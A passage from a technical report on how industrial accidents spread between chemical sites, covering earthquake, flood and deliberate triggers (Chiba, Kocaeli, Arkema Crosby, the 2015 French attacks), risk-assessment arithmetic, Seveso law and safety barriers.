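The earthquake off Japan's east coast on 11 March 2011 damaged 1,404 oil storage and petrochemical installations, and the tsunami damaged 1,807, according to government figures cited in *Natech risk management in Japan after Fukushima* (Krausmann and Cruz, 2021). Most of the earthquake damage led to only minor spills. The worst accident caused by the shaking, at the Cosmo Oil refinery in Chiba, began with one tank.

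The tank was one of 17 LPG spheres. Staff had filled it for an inspection with water, which is 1.8 times as heavy as LPG. It had stood full for 12 days, although good practice is two or three. The Joint Research Centre's *eNatech*, a database of Natech events, records that the main shock broke some of the braces between the tank's legs. An aftershock half an hour later brought the tank down, severing LPG pipes. Workers had earlier locked an emergency valve open because of minor air leaks, and once the gas ignited nobody could reach the valve to close it. The neighbouring sphere burst in a BLEVE, and the fire destroyed all 17 spheres.

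Blast and debris from the explosions then started fires at two neighbouring petrochemical companies. The earthquake caused only the primary event, and those fires would presumably not have happened if the first tank had stayed up. Chiba therefore counts as a domino effect between operators, and a clearer one than any of the six European cases from the 2009 workshop.

Greater distance would have helped here, unlike at Kocaeli. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists the tight spacing of the LPG tanks and the closeness of the neighbouring plants among the root causes. But searchers found pieces of the tanks more than six kilometres away, so no practical spacing would have removed the danger from fragments.

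### Losing water, power and access

Natural hazards make a chain of accidents more likely to start and harder to stop. Steinberg and Cruz visited 19 industrial plants affected by the Kocaeli earthquake, and Girgin reports that all of them had lost electricity, lost water or water pressure, and run short of staff. Loss of electricity was a significant factor in causing accidents or hampering the response in 74 per cent of cases, and loss of water in 37 per cent. The sample is small, but the region's two largest accidents fit the pattern.

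The refinery drew all its water from a lake, and the earthquake wrecked the pumping stations and the main pipelines. It had about 36,000 cubic metres stored on site, but the tanks had no covers and much of it slopped out. Without mains electricity, the pumps had to run on diesel generators at a much lower capacity. Firefighters gave up after 16 hours, and the authorities evacuated everyone within five kilometres.

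At AKSA, the leak itself made a safeguard unusable. The emergency generator stood near the tanks and was not explosion-proof, so staff could not start it in air full of flammable vapour. They had to spread foam by hand until they had moved the generator to a safe distance.

A shared cause can also block access for responders. At a refinery in the Sendai port area, which caught fire after the 2011 tsunami, debris blocked the roads, and firefighting began only four days later. Burning sulphur also produced a toxic cloud, which forced an evacuation and further delayed the response. Another operator's liquefied natural gas tank stood just south of the burning section, and the tsunami had released flammable substances at a third site beyond it. According to Krausmann and Cruz, responders took great care to keep those releases from igniting, since the gas tank might not have withstood heat from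 both sides. A model that starts from one fire would not include this case, in which a single tsunami created two possible primary events around the same target.

Whether a heated tank fails depends heavily on how soon crews start to cool it. Crews may start later after an earthquake, so a probability of spread that is reasonable on an ordinary day may be much too low.

Suppose that a failure at either of the two sites in the worked example could also spread to the other. The table gives the frequency with which the earthquake leads to accidents at both.

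| Probability of spread | Accidents at both sites |
|---|---|
| No spread, only direct damage | once in 400,000 years |
| 5 per cent, with water and fire crews | once in about 140,000 years |
| 50 per cent, without them | once in 20,000 years |

In the last row, 95 per cent of the joint accidents come from a chain of accidents and 5 per cent from the earthquake breaking both tanks. More distance between the sites would therefore prevent most of them, even though the earthquake is a shared cause.

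### Arkema Crosby, 2017

A common cause can also defeat every safeguard at a single site. The Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, made organic peroxides, some of which decompose and burn unless they stay cold. Hurricane Harvey flooded the plant in August 2017. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and reported in *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018) that the company had listed several layers of protection: duplicate refrigeration systems, emergency generators, liquid nitrogen and refrigerated trailers. The flood disabled the refrigeration, generators and nitrogen system, and then some of the trailers.

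Staff had moved the peroxides into nine trailers but could not get three of the trailers to higher ground. Those three caught fire over two days, and the emergency services burned the other six so that residents could return. More than 350,000 pounds (about 160 tonnes) of peroxide burned. Twenty-one people sought medical attention, and more than 200 had to stay away from their homes for a week.

If four independent safeguards each failed once in 10 demands, all four would fail together once in 10,000 demands. In a flood deep enough to reach all of them, all four would certainly fail. The accident would then be as frequent as such floods, and adding a fifth safeguard at the same height would not make it less frequent.

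This could have happened even if nobody had been careless about the individual safeguards. The CSB thinks the safeguards would probably have withstood a 100-year flood, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. But the team that analysed the plant's hazards had documented no flood risk, and long-serving employees could not remember more than two feet of water on the site. Harvey brought over five feet in places. The company's insurer had identified the flood risk in a report a year earlier, but most of the site's staff seem not to have known about the report.

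### Power cuts and other shared causes

Sites can also share a cause without a natural disaster. In Belgium in 2008, a power failure started an accident in which a refinery's flare failed and sprayed its neighbours with oil. A regional power cut could expose many sites to this kind of failure at once.

Suppose a power cut hits two neighbouring plants once in 10 years, and each plant needs power to keep a reactive product cold. If each plant's backup generator fails to start one time in 50, each plant loses its cooling once in 500 years, and both lose it together once in 25,000 years. Treating the two losses of cooling as independent would give once in 250,000 years. The error is only tenfold because power cuts are fairly common. But if the same contractor maintained both generators and made the same mistake on each, both plants could lose cooling together almost as often as either plant loses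 it.

Shared services can create this kind of dependence. Neighbouring companies may save money by sharing a fire station, a water main or a stock of foam, but a single earthquake or flood can then deprive them all of that protection. Agreements to lend each other fire crews have the same weakness, since after an earthquake each company may need its crew on its own site.

### How a Natech QRA combines the probabilities

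A Natech QRA extends the ordinary method to accidents triggered by natural hazards, and it needs two more inputs. A *hazard curve* gives the frequency with which an earthquake or flood exceeds each level of intensity at the site. A *fragility curve* gives the probability that a piece of equipment suffers damage at each intensity. *UQ state-dependent framework for seismic fragility assessment of industrial components* (2024) explains that this approach is appealing because experts can study the hazard and the equipment separately and then combine their results with the total probability theorem. They multiply the frequency of each band of intensity by the probability of damage in that band, then add up the products.

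The next table does this for two identical sites, using invented figures. On the hazard curve, moderate or worse shaking occurs once in 100 years, strong or worse shaking once in 1,000 years, and extreme shaking once in 10,000 years.

| Shaking | Frequency per year | Probability of damage at each site | One given site damaged, per year | Both sites damaged, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.000009 | 0.000000009 |
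| Strong | 0.0009 | 0.05 | 0.000045 | 0.00000225 |
| Extreme | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.000025 |
| Total | 0.01 | | 0.000104 | 0.0000273 |

An earthquake damages both sites about once in 37,000 years. An analyst who first averaged the probability of damage over all earthquakes would get about 1 per cent per site, and a joint frequency of 0.01 × 0.0104 × 0.0104 per year, or once in about 925,000 years, which is 25 times too low. The analyst has to combine the sites within each band of earthquake severity before adding the bands, because extreme earthquakes cause about half of the single failures but 92 per cent of the joint ones.

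When there are several tanks, the analyst calculates the probability of each combination of failures in the same way, and each combination can also start a domino effect.

Fragility curves usually describe undamaged equipment in its normal state, but when the Chiba tank fell, it was full of water and the main shock had already broken some of its braces. The 2024 framework deals with damage that accumulates over a sequence of earthquakes, which has been studied much less than damage from a single shock.

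Hazard curves can also be doubtful, and people may read them too optimistically. A 1976 study for the TUPRAS refinery estimated that a magnitude 7.5 earthquake would happen nearby once in 125 years, which implies about a one in three chance of one during the 50-year life of the new tanks. Yet the study gave the maximum expected magnitude for that period as only 6.5 to 7.0. At Crosby, the nearest water gauge had recorded three 100-year floods since 1994, when the expected number was about 0.25.

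### A flood and a tank farm

*Assessment of risk modification due to safety barrier performance degradation* (Misuri, Landucci and Cozzani, 2021) includes the loss of safeguards in a quantitative risk assessment of accidents triggered by natural hazards (Natech). Its example is a 500-year flood, two metres deep, at a site with nine atmospheric tanks and four pressurised vessels. The flood has a 0.411 probability of breaking a petrol tank, and the petrol then has a 0.9 probability of igniting. Such a fire is therefore expected about once in 1,350 years (0.002 × 0.411 × 0.9 per year).

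The fire threatens two other atmospheric tanks and two pressurised vessels. The method then works out how the flood affects each safeguard. The pressure relief valves keep working because they sit on top of the vessels. The foam and water systems fail completely because the flood cuts the power and submerges the pumps and backup generators. Fireproofing falls from 99.9 to 85 per cent effective, a figure taken from a survey of experts.

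The published probabilities imply that, in these conditions, a fire would cause at least one more tank or vessel to catch fire or fail in almost 99 per cent of cases, although the emergency services would usually limit the consequences. At least one pressurised vessel would fail in about 14 per cent of cases.

Misuri and colleagues conclude that accounting for damaged safeguards raises the estimated risk by about an order of magnitude. Their maps of individual risk fit that conclusion, but expected deaths hardly change, and an index that gives extra weight to accidents with many deaths rises about fourfold. Their example also assumes that nobody leaves before or during the flood, which probably overstates the deaths.

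In another respect, the example may understate the problem, because it assumes that the flood breaks only one tank to keep the calculation simple. If the other eight atmospheric tanks were equally vulnerable, the flood would break at least two of the nine in about 94 per cent of cases. The method can handle several simultaneous fires, but the published result leaves out simultaneous tank failures, the feature that most distinguishes a natural disaster from an ordinary accident.

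### What the law says about natural hazards

The 2012 directive requires upper-tier operators to cover natural causes, "for example earthquakes or floods", in the accident scenarios of their safety reports. The directive lists these separately from external causes such as domino effects. Lower-tier operators, who need no safety report, have no equivalent explicit duty.

Each operator therefore considers what an earthquake would do to its own site. The directive does not ask anyone to calculate how often the same earthquake would damage several sites. National risk assessments do not necessarily fill this gap. *Dealing with cascading multi-hazard risks in national risk assessment* reports that countries do not consider Natech risks systematically in them.

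In its 2025 report on the directive, the European Commission said it expected climate change to make natural events more frequent and intense, and called this a new challenge for industrial safety. It described sharing knowledge and good practice between authorities and experts as an essential part of the response, but announced no new duty on natural hazards. That seems modest, because a safety report based on past floods would become less accurate even if nothing on the site changed.

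### Do domino groups capture shared causes?

Domino groups also bring together some sites that could fail from the same cause, although they are not formed for that purpose. Sites close enough to damage each other usually feel the same earthquake shaking and often share a flood plain, a water main and a fire brigade. Their operators already exchange information, so they could include details of flood levels and backup supplies with little extra work. But Article 9 does not mention these details, and a group can meet its duties without discussing them.

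The larger gap concerns sites too far apart to form a group. No fire at TUPRAS could have reached AKSA across the bay, so an authority applying Article 9 would have had no reason to link them. Yet both had to ask for outside help, including foam and pumps, on the same day. The directive mentions geographical position together with proximity, so a shared fault line is probably not enough by itself to group them.

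A shared hazard can involve many sites. *Compound NaTech risk assessment in dense industrial clusters* (2026) examined 170 upper-tier facilities in the industrial corridor between Kocaeli and Gebze. It found that 68 per cent stood within 10 kilometres of the North Anatolian Fault, and 34 per cent lay in areas exposed to both earthquakes and floods. The study chose facilities for detailed assessment using scores based partly on the judgement of 23 experts. These scores do not measure how often many facilities would fail together.

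A domino group of more than a hundred sites would be useless for exchanging accident scenarios, since most members could never damage one another. It would be more practical for authorities to keep a second list based on shared hazards and services, showing which sites flood at the same river level or depend on the same pumping station. Emergency planners need this list more than operators do, because they decide where to send firefighting foam. Marrazzo and Ricchiuti similarly argue that studies of an industrial area should consider the several simultaneous accidents that a natural hazard may trigger. Japan has made some progress towards this since 2011, with guidelines for assessing earthquake risk across a whole industrial park.

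## What changes when an accident is started deliberately?

An attacker, like a flood, can damage several tanks at once. Unlike the likelihood of a flood, the likelihood of an attack can depend on a site's safeguards, because an attacker can study them and act accordingly. This undermines the frequencies in an ordinary quantitative risk assessment (QRA). The physics stays the same once something is burning, so a tank's time to failure does not depend on how the nearby fire started.

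### Why accident frequencies do not carry over

BARPI (2017), the office in the French environment ministry that runs the ARIA accident database, counted 881 proven or suspected malicious acts at regulated industrial facilities between 1992 and 2015, about 3.5 per cent of the events in the database. Only 15 happened at Seveso sites. Since France has roughly 1,200 such sites, an analyst might calculate a rate of one malicious act per site every 1,900 years and use it in a quantitative risk assessment alongside the rate for corrosion.

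The long-run average is a poor guide to how many malicious acts to expect next year. Five of the 15 happened in 2015, and the other 23 years averaged 0.43 a year. If malicious acts happened at random at that rate, a year with five or more would occur about once in 11,000 years. Some of the increase may be due to better reporting after the first attack that summer, but attacks also depend on politics, grievances and imitation, which can change within weeks.

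An attacker also chooses when to strike, whereas a QRA averages over day and night, full and empty buildings, and all wind directions.

An analyst also cannot treat simultaneous fires as independent, because one person can start several in a night. Investigators of the 2015 tank fires described below took the fact that the explosions were simultaneous as one sign of malicious intent.

An attack can also make safeguards more likely to fail than their usual failure rates suggest. An engineer may know that a foam system fails to start once in 100 demands, but that figure accounts for wear and poor maintenance, not deliberate interference. The flood at Crosby disabled every safeguard it reached, and an attacker could also disable safeguards that no flood would reach.

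### The French attacks of June and July 2015

On 26 June 2015 a man attacked a lower-tier industrial gas plant at Saint-Quentin-Fallavier, near Lyon. Hinnant and Cipriani, in *Gruesome attack on Air Products' plant in France*, reported for the Associated Press that day that the attack had killed one person and injured two, and that a car had crashed through the gate. BARPI later reported that the attacker was a certified delivery driver who entered the site and drove his van into a building, where it exploded. If so, a stronger gate would not have kept him out.

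According to CHEManager (2015), a trade magazine, President Hollande said the aim was to blow up the plant. The explosion damaged the building and some machinery. Firefighters arrived in less than ten minutes, found the driver opening gas bottles and overpowered him. Two bottles were burning, and the crew and plant staff closed the valves at once. The fire did not spread, and no plant employee was physically injured.

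On 14 July, France's national holiday, two explosions at about 3 a.m. set fire to two large hydrocarbon tanks 300 metres apart at a petrochemical complex in Berre-l'Étang, near Marseille. The site's own crew put out the first fire by 4.35 a.m., but did not start on the second until 6.20 and finished at 11.15. The next day an inspection found an ignition device and damage at a third tank, which had not caught fire. About a year later a court jailed a suspect, who had apparently acted alone, pending trial.

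BARPI describes no spread from either burning tank to another, and both tanks kept their structure. The two fires at Berre therefore had a common cause, the person who set them, and were not a domino effect. They might still have spread if crews had not used 170 cubic metres of foam. Because the fires were simultaneous, the second tank burned for more than three hours before the crew could turn to it, far longer than the response times engineers assume when they set heat thresholds.

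Harm still spread beyond the site. Vapour from the damaged tanks and their basins polluted the air for about ten days, and nearby residents complained of headaches and sore throats. Two weeks after the fires, hydrocarbons surfaced outside the site boundary, about 100 metres from the storage area.

### Later cases

In October 2015 hackers attacked a tidal turbine off the island of Ouessant in Brittany with ransomware, software that encrypts data until the victim pays. The operator shut down the server and cleaned the system, and the turbine stood idle for two weeks. There was no fire and the electricity grid was unaffected. An attack like this can be launched from far away, and distance between neighbouring sites gives no protection against it if they share a computer network or a software supplier. BARPI's *Lessons learnt from industrial accidents* (2023), the brochure of a later seminar,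 includes vulnerable information systems among its themes.

The only later deliberate explosion at a Seveso site in BARPI's account happened in October 2016, at a fireworks store in Villeneuve-sur-Lot. It killed the person who caused it, and BARPI treats it as a suicide, not an attack on the company. The site's intruder alarm had been out of order for two days, and an object covered a camera. Explosions continued for at least ten seconds inside the storeroom, but earth walls and the distance from other land uses, both designed with accidents in mind, kept the fragments on the site.

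None of these cases is a deliberate domino effect between two operators. BARPI does mention one in which someone set fire to delivery lorries at an oil depot next to a Seveso site, but it does not say whether the neighbouring site was damaged. Of the 881 malicious acts, more than 80 per cent had mainly economic consequences. This is only partly reassuring, because a handful of cases is too few to estimate the probability that a deliberate fire spreads.

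### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts usually replace the frequency of an accident with three quantities, which they multiply to get the risk. *Threat* is the likelihood that someone makes an attempt, *vulnerability* is the probability that the attempt succeeds given the protection in place, and *consequence* is the loss if it does.

Suppose a site can expect one attempted attack every 500 years, one attempt in four would succeed, and a successful attack would kill eight people on average. The risk is 0.002 × 0.25 × 8 = 0.004 deaths per year. If nobody can credibly estimate how often attacks are attempted, the analyst can leave that figure out and compare sites by expected deaths per attempt, here 0.25 × 8 = 2.

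Domino effects are part of the consequence of an attack. If a fire at the site could spread to a neighbour, the consequence includes the expected deaths there, and the models that follow an accident through a cluster can estimate the probability of spread. Most of the safety analysis is therefore still useful.

A serious weakness of the formula is that its three quantities are not independent. If better locks halve the vulnerability, the formula halves the risk. The true reduction could be greater if the locks also discourage attempts, or close to zero for the cluster as a whole if the attacker chooses a neighbouring site instead. Accidental causes do not shift in this way. Lightning, for example, is no more likely to strike a neighbour's tank because the first tank has been fireproofed.

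BARPI's less mathematical advice is to consider possible accident scenarios together with the vulnerability of the installations and who the perpetrators might be. Its list of measures includes patrols, fences, cooperation with the police, checks on subcontractors and training staff to report unusual behaviour. The Saint-Quentin-Fallavier case suggests that checks on subcontractors are at least as important as fences.

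Research on deliberate domino effects is fairly new. Chen and colleagues date the first method for managing them to 2008, and only seven of the 139 journal papers they classified from a 2019 search deal mainly with security. These security papers cover three strategies: securing critical installations, limiting the consequences of an attack and making a site less attractive to attack.

### Protection against someone who adapts

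Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, deals with attackers who react to the defences. In the most common type of security model, the defender first commits to an allocation of protection. The attacker observes it and then chooses whatever does the most damage. The defender looks for the allocation that minimises this damage.

In a simple example, one patrol has to cover two sites, X and Y. An attack succeeds unless the patrol is at the site attacked. A successful attack would cause a loss of 100 units at X and 60 at Y. The attacker knows how the patrol divides its time but not where it is at a given moment.

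| Patrol's time at X | Expected loss, attack on X | Expected loss, attack on Y | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 62.5% | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Guarding only the more valuable site is the worst of the three plans. The best plan makes both sites equally attractive to the attacker, and it works only if the patrol's movements are unpredictable.

Now suppose that a fire at Y would spread to X half the time, whether or not the patrol is at X. An attack on Y then causes a loss of 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 110. If the patrol kept to the old plan, the expected loss from such an attack would be 0.625 × 110, or about 69. The best plan now puts the patrol at Y 52 per cent of the time, which reduces the highest expected loss to about 52. An analysis that ignored the domino effect would assign too little protection to Y, and X would suffer part of the resulting loss.

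These models assume a well-informed attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. This is sensible for planning against the worst, but it fits the known cases poorly. The Ouessant hackers presumably wanted money, and another of the five acts at Seveso sites in 2015 was a fuel spill after a strike. More elaborate models include several types of attacker with different aims, but the analyst then has to estimate how likely each type is, which brings back the problem of the unknown threat.

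### What the law covers

It is unclear whether the 2012 directive covers attacks. The European Parliament and Council define a major accident as an event "resulting from uncontrolled developments in the course of the operation of any establishment". A tank fire started by an arsonist could fit, because the definition doesn't mention intent, although one could argue that a bomb has nothing to do with the operation of the site. A safety report must cover operational, external and natural causes, and the directive's examples do not include sabotage. The test for a domino group doesn't depend on intent either, so an authority would identify the same groups whatever started the accident.

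France used the Seveso system to respond to the Berre fires of 2015. The environment ministry met major operators three days after the fires and announced that inspectors would visit Seveso sites before the end of the year with malicious acts in mind. It also planned joint exercises with the police.

The EU's directive on the resilience of critical entities, adopted in December 2022, explicitly covers attacks. It requires member states to identify, by 17 July 2026, the organisations that provide essential services in eleven sectors, including energy, transport and drinking water. These organisations must assess risks that include sabotage and terrorism, take measures such as physical protection, and report serious incidents, normally within 24 hours.

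Whether a company has a legal duty to prepare for sabotage depends on how badly an incident would disrupt a service, not on how much harm a release would do. An oil refinery could qualify while the pesticide warehouse beside it does not, since chemical manufacturing is not one of the eleven sectors covered. A companion directive on cyber security does cover chemical manufacturing. A domino group can therefore contain one company with this duty and several without it, even though a fire at any of them could reach the others.

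The new Seveso reporting form has optional entries on malicious acts and cyber security. The European Commission does not explain why it included them. They appear alongside pipelines and airports in a part of the form about national rules and good practice for activities outside the directive, so the Commission probably sees security as a gap in the directive and wants to know how national rules fill it. It may have been prompted by the security risks described in its 2025 report, which are linked to Russia's war against Ukraine and to "hostile hybrid activities", a term for sabotage, cyber attacks and similar acts short of open war.

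### Informing the neighbours without informing an attacker

The European Union's *Items of information to the public as provided for in Article 14(1)*, an annex to the 2012 Seveso directive, requires every establishment's name, full address, activities and dangerous substances to be public. For upper-tier sites, the public must also be able to find out what accidents could happen. The European Commission reports that this information was permanently available for 96 per cent of establishments.

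The same information could help someone planning an attack. The French ministry put the conflict between transparency and protecting sensitive data on its agenda after Berre, and member states raised it again in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. In a statement for that year's conference on the United Nations convention on industrial accidents, the Council of the EU condemned Russian attacks on energy infrastructure as a gross violation of the convention's aims. It is unclear what came of the member states' concerns. *EU Activity Seveso*, a page by the process safety industry body EPSC, lists a February 2025 meeting of the Commission's Seveso expert group, with the minutes still to come.

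The directive already allows some secrecy. Under Article 22, anyone can request information that an authority holds, but the authority can refuse or restrict it, even if it is normally public, on the grounds in the EU's 2003 directive on environmental information, which include public security. An operator can also ask the authority to withhold parts of its safety report or inventory, and must then supply an edited version. Under Article 23, a person whose request fails can seek a review.

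Much of the conflict between sharing safety information and protecting security details disappears when each group receives only the information it needs. Residents need to recognise the alarm and know whether to stay indoors. A neighbouring operator needs to know how much heat or blast could reach its tanks and how soon. Neither needs to know the patrol schedule or the layout of the control system.

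The exchange of information between operators in a domino group is harder to handle, because Article 9 does not say how to protect it. Scenarios from ten companies are more sensitive together than any one of them is alone, and the staff and contractors of every company that holds the full set may have access to it. One solution would be for the authority to keep the full set and tell each operator only about the effects that could reach its own site. Operators would then have less chance to notice mistakes in one another's assumptions.

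Too much secrecy would also do harm. Malicious acts are a small share of recorded industrial events in France, and a neighbour who doesn't know about a hazard is less prepared for all the other kinds. Published safety data also seem to have mattered little in the known cases. The driver at Saint-Quentin-Fallavier had access through his work, and the person who died at the fireworks store lived next door. BARPI does not report how the Berre suspect planned the fires. A hostile state might make more use of a public register covering thousands of sites, though it could easily find a refinery without one.

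## What can stop an accident from spreading?

A *safety barrier* is a measure that stops or slows the spread of an accident. Barriers against fire can work by delaying the failure of a heated tank. Only measures already in place when an explosion happens can help against blast and fragments.

### Distance and smaller stocks

Distance protects very well against heat and needs no water, power or staff. By the time-to-failure formula, an atmospheric tank of 1,000 cubic metres exposed to 40 kW/m² from a fire lasts about 5 minutes. At twice the distance, it receives about 10 kW/m² and lasts 23 minutes. Cozzani and colleagues convert a time to failure of *t* minutes into a probability of failure at a refinery with the probit Y = 9.261 − 1.85 ln(*t*). By this formula, doubling the distance cuts the probability from 91 to 6 per cent.

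Distance is a weaker defence against blast, and a poor one against fragments.

A smaller stock limits the size of the accident, but the fireball shrinks less than the stock does. *Agent-based model and simulation of mitigated domino scenarios in chemical tank farms* (Ovidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calculates a fireball's diameter in metres as 5.8 times the cube root of the fuel's mass in kilograms. Halving the fuel in a vessel from 100 to 50 tonnes therefore reduces the diameter only from 269 to 214 metres. Storing the other 50 tonnes in a second vessel nearby would also give the accident another vessel to spread to. Ovidi and colleagues note that such measures belong to the early design of a plant and are hard to apply to an existing one.

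A company that keeps its own tanks well back from the fence can still lose the protection of distance if its neighbour puts a tank on the other side. Authorities do not always prevent this. Inspectors told Larsen and colleagues that most Seveso authorities had little control over local permits for new high-risk sites, and that land-use planning seldom considered domino effects.

### Passive protection

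Passive barriers are permanently in place and do not need to be switched on. The most common is fireproofing, a heat-resistant coating that slows the heating of a vessel's wall. It protects against heat and flame contact but not against blast. Cozzani and colleagues add 70 minutes to the time to failure for coatings designed to withstand severe fires, and nothing for ordinary glass or rock wool. Ovidi and colleagues allow at most 60 minutes, because the coating conducts more heat as it degrades. Fireproofing fails if damaged or badly fitted, and it can hide corrosion and leaks in the steel underneath.

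A pressure relief valve lets vapour out of a heated vessel, which limits the pressure inside. The hot steel still loses its strength, so the valve hardly delays the vessel's failure unless the vessel is also fireproofed.

A bund, the wall or bank around a tank, holds spilled liquid. It keeps burning fuel from flowing to the next tank and limits the size of the pool, which reduces the heat from a fire. Liquid can still escape if a drain valve is open or the spill is larger than the bund can hold. Blast walls protect against overpressure and against fragments that fly low enough to hit them. They shelter only a limited area, since a blast wave bends over and around an obstacle. A wall that is too weak for the explosion can itself break into fragments.

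### Active protection

Active barriers must be activated to work. Ovidi and colleagues describe them as usually working in three steps: a detector senses the fire, a control system processes the signal, and a pump, valve or person acts on it. If any of these steps fails, the barrier fails.

Water deluge systems spray the exposed vessel to keep its wall cool, while foam systems act on the burning tank. Emergency shutdown closes valves to cut off the fuel, and depressurisation empties a vessel to reduce its pressure and the amount it could release. These measures mainly help prevent an accident from spreading through heat. Shutdown can also weaken a blast if it stops a leak before the vapour cloud grows large.

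Shutdown systems do little in the first minutes. Cozzani and colleagues allow 3 minutes for one to isolate a leak. In their case study, a 407 m³ atmospheric petrol tank exposed to 60 kW/m² from a jet fire also fails after about 3 minutes.

### Two numbers for each barrier

Most later studies take their method from *Quantitative assessment of safety barrier performance in the prevention of domino scenarios* (Landucci, Argenti and colleagues, 2015). That paper describes each barrier by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work when needed, and its *effectiveness*, the chance that it prevents escalation if it works. Engineers had long used the first number, but the second matters particularly for domino effects because many barriers delay escalation without preventing it. *Quantitative Evaluation of the Safety Barriers to Prevent Fired Domino Effect* (Argenti and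 Landucci, 2015) uses both numbers in a simplified method for industrial risk assessments.

Cozzani and colleagues list these values:

| Barrier | Failure on demand | Effect when it works |
|---|---|---|
| Foam-water sprinklers, atmospheric tank | 0.54% | Control the fire in 95.4% of cases |
| Water deluge, LPG vessel | 4.3% | Halves the heat |
| Emergency shutdown, separator | 0.04% | Isolates the leak within 3 minutes |
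| Pressure relief valve | 1% | Adds no time by itself |
| Fireproofing | 0.1% | Adds 70 minutes |
| Outside fire crews | 10% | Save the tank only if they are ready before it fails |

The sprinklers have a 0.9946 probability of operating and, if they operate, a 0.954 probability of controlling the fire, so they succeed about 95 per cent of the time. Most failures are fires that the sprinklers reach but do not control, so better pump maintenance would hardly improve the result. The 0.954 is the lowest figure in the statistics that Cozzani and colleagues consulted, from bodies such as the US National Fire Protection Association. Those statistics probably cover many ordinary buildings, and a petrol tank fire may be harder to control.

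The deluge is harder to represent, because the method gives it an effectiveness of 1 even though it only halves the heat. Take a pressurised vessel of 100 cubic metres exposed to 60 kW/m². Without deluge it lasts almost 10 minutes and has a 53 per cent probability of failing. With deluge it receives 30 kW/m², lasts almost 19 minutes and has a 13 per cent probability. Allowing for the times when the deluge does not start, the result is:

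0.957 × 0.13 + 0.043 × 0.53 ≈ 0.14

Taking the effectiveness of 1 to mean that deluge always prevents escalation would give 0.043 × 0.53, or about 2 per cent, which is a sixth of the correct figure. On the same curve, fireproofing alone would reduce the probability of failure to about 0.06 per cent.

The values are uncertain. The halving of the heat comes from experiments on horizontal pressurised vessels, but the failure probabilities for active systems come from combining generic component data. Valente, Reniers and Cozzani's *Techno-Economic Analysis of Protection Barriers Against Fire-Induced Domino Effects* gives deluge a failure probability of 1 per cent, less than a quarter of the value in the table, although it cites the same line of work by Landucci and others.

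### Two barriers on one water main

Suppose that a tank fire has a 50 per cent chance of spreading to a neighbouring tank if nothing intervenes. The burning tank has a foam system and the exposed tank has a deluge. To keep the example simple, assume that either one prevents the escalation if it works, and that each fails in one fire out of 20. If their failures are independent, the probability of escalation is:

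0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125, or one fire in 800

If both systems draw on the same water main, and the main is out of action one time in 100, it accounts for a fifth of each system's failures. When the main works, each system fails independently about 4 per cent of the time. The probability that both fail is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04 × 0.04, or about 0.0116. The probability of escalation is 0.0058, so about one fire in 170 escalates.

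Assuming that the barriers fail independently gives a probability nearly five times too low, and the error grows with every barrier added to the same main. A third system like the other two would reduce the probability to about one in 200, not the one in 16,000 calculated by assuming independence. A second main, fed by a separate pump, would reduce it far more than a third spray system.

Analysts sometimes allow for shared failures with a *beta factor*, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its duplicate. Cozzani and colleagues use 5 per cent. Two pumps that each fail once in 100 demands would both fail once in 10,000 demands if their failures were independent, but about six times as often with this factor. Cozzani and colleagues seem to apply the correction to components within each system. Their event tree still multiplies the probabilities for different barriers, so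 an analyst has to check separately whether the barriers share water or power.

### How long responders take

In *Domino effect triggered by fire* (2017), Landucci, Bucelli and colleagues break the emergency response into stages. They allow 5 minutes to detect the fire and raise the alarm, and 20 minutes for staff to begin fighting it with equipment on the site. Outside crews take 12 minutes to turn out and drive there, 7 to deploy their equipment and 8 for extra set-up, which makes 32 minutes including the alarm. If they have to bring in water or call for help from another region, they need another 30 to 60 minutes.

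The time-to-failure formulas give the strongest heat that a vessel could survive while it waits:

| Response | Minutes | Atmospheric tank, 1,000 m³ | Pressurised vessel, 100 m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated crew, as Ovidi and colleagues assume | 5 | 39 kW/m² | 120 kW/m² |
| Site staff | 20 | 11.5 kW/m² | 28 kW/m² |
| Outside crews | 32 | 7.6 kW/m² | 17 kW/m² |
| Outside crews, with extra water or regional help | 62–92 | 3.0–4.2 kW/m² | 5.6–8.5 kW/m² |

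The formulas are cautious, so some vessels would last longer than calculated, but outside crews would often still be too late for a tank that receives the usual threshold of 15 kW/m². Fireproofing can give crews enough time. With a good coating, the petrol tank that lasted 3 minutes would last about 73 minutes, and the crews need 32.

Harsh conditions can delay the emergency response until it is too late to prevent escalation. Landucci and colleagues score a site from 0 to 1 for cold, wind, snow, fog, darkness and remoteness, with weights based on the views of the company's own staff. At the worst score, each stage on the site takes twice as long, driving takes 60 minutes, and the probability that the emergency response fails rises from 10 to 90 per cent. The crews would then need about 100 minutes, which is longer than even the fireproofed tank would last.

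The probit function that converts time to failure into a probability already accounts for part of the emergency response, because it is based on the times allowed for the alarm and for the site's own staff to act. An analyst who adds the staff's response as a separate barrier counts it twice.

### What barriers achieve in modelled tank farms

The case study by Cozzani and colleagues shows how easily a calculation can make a set of barriers look more effective than it is. The petrol tank was protected by foam sprinklers, a relief valve and outside crews. The reported frequency of an unmitigated domino effect fell by four orders of magnitude, from once in about 200,000 years to once in 4 billion. But the study counts a failure as unmitigated only if all three barriers fail. The relief valve could not delay the tank's failure and the crews could not arrive in time, yet together they account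 for a factor of 1,000 in the reported reduction. The frequency of any failure of the tank, mitigated or not, fell only about tenfold, to once in 2.2 million years, entirely because of the sprinklers.

Ovidi and colleagues simulated a cluster of 22 tanks in which one tank of liquefied natural gas caught fire. They compared four levels of protection:

| Protection | Atmospheric tanks | Two pressurised tanks |
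|---|---|---|
| None | All fail, mostly within about 2 minutes | 91 and 95% fail |
| Foam on atmospheric tanks | About 98% fail, within 3 to 5 minutes | Probability falls by 30 to 40% |
| As above, with deluge and fireproofing on pressurised tanks | About 98% fail | Under 5% fail |
| As above, with a crew acting after 5 minutes | Probability falls by 8 to 86%, least near the fire | Under 5% fail |

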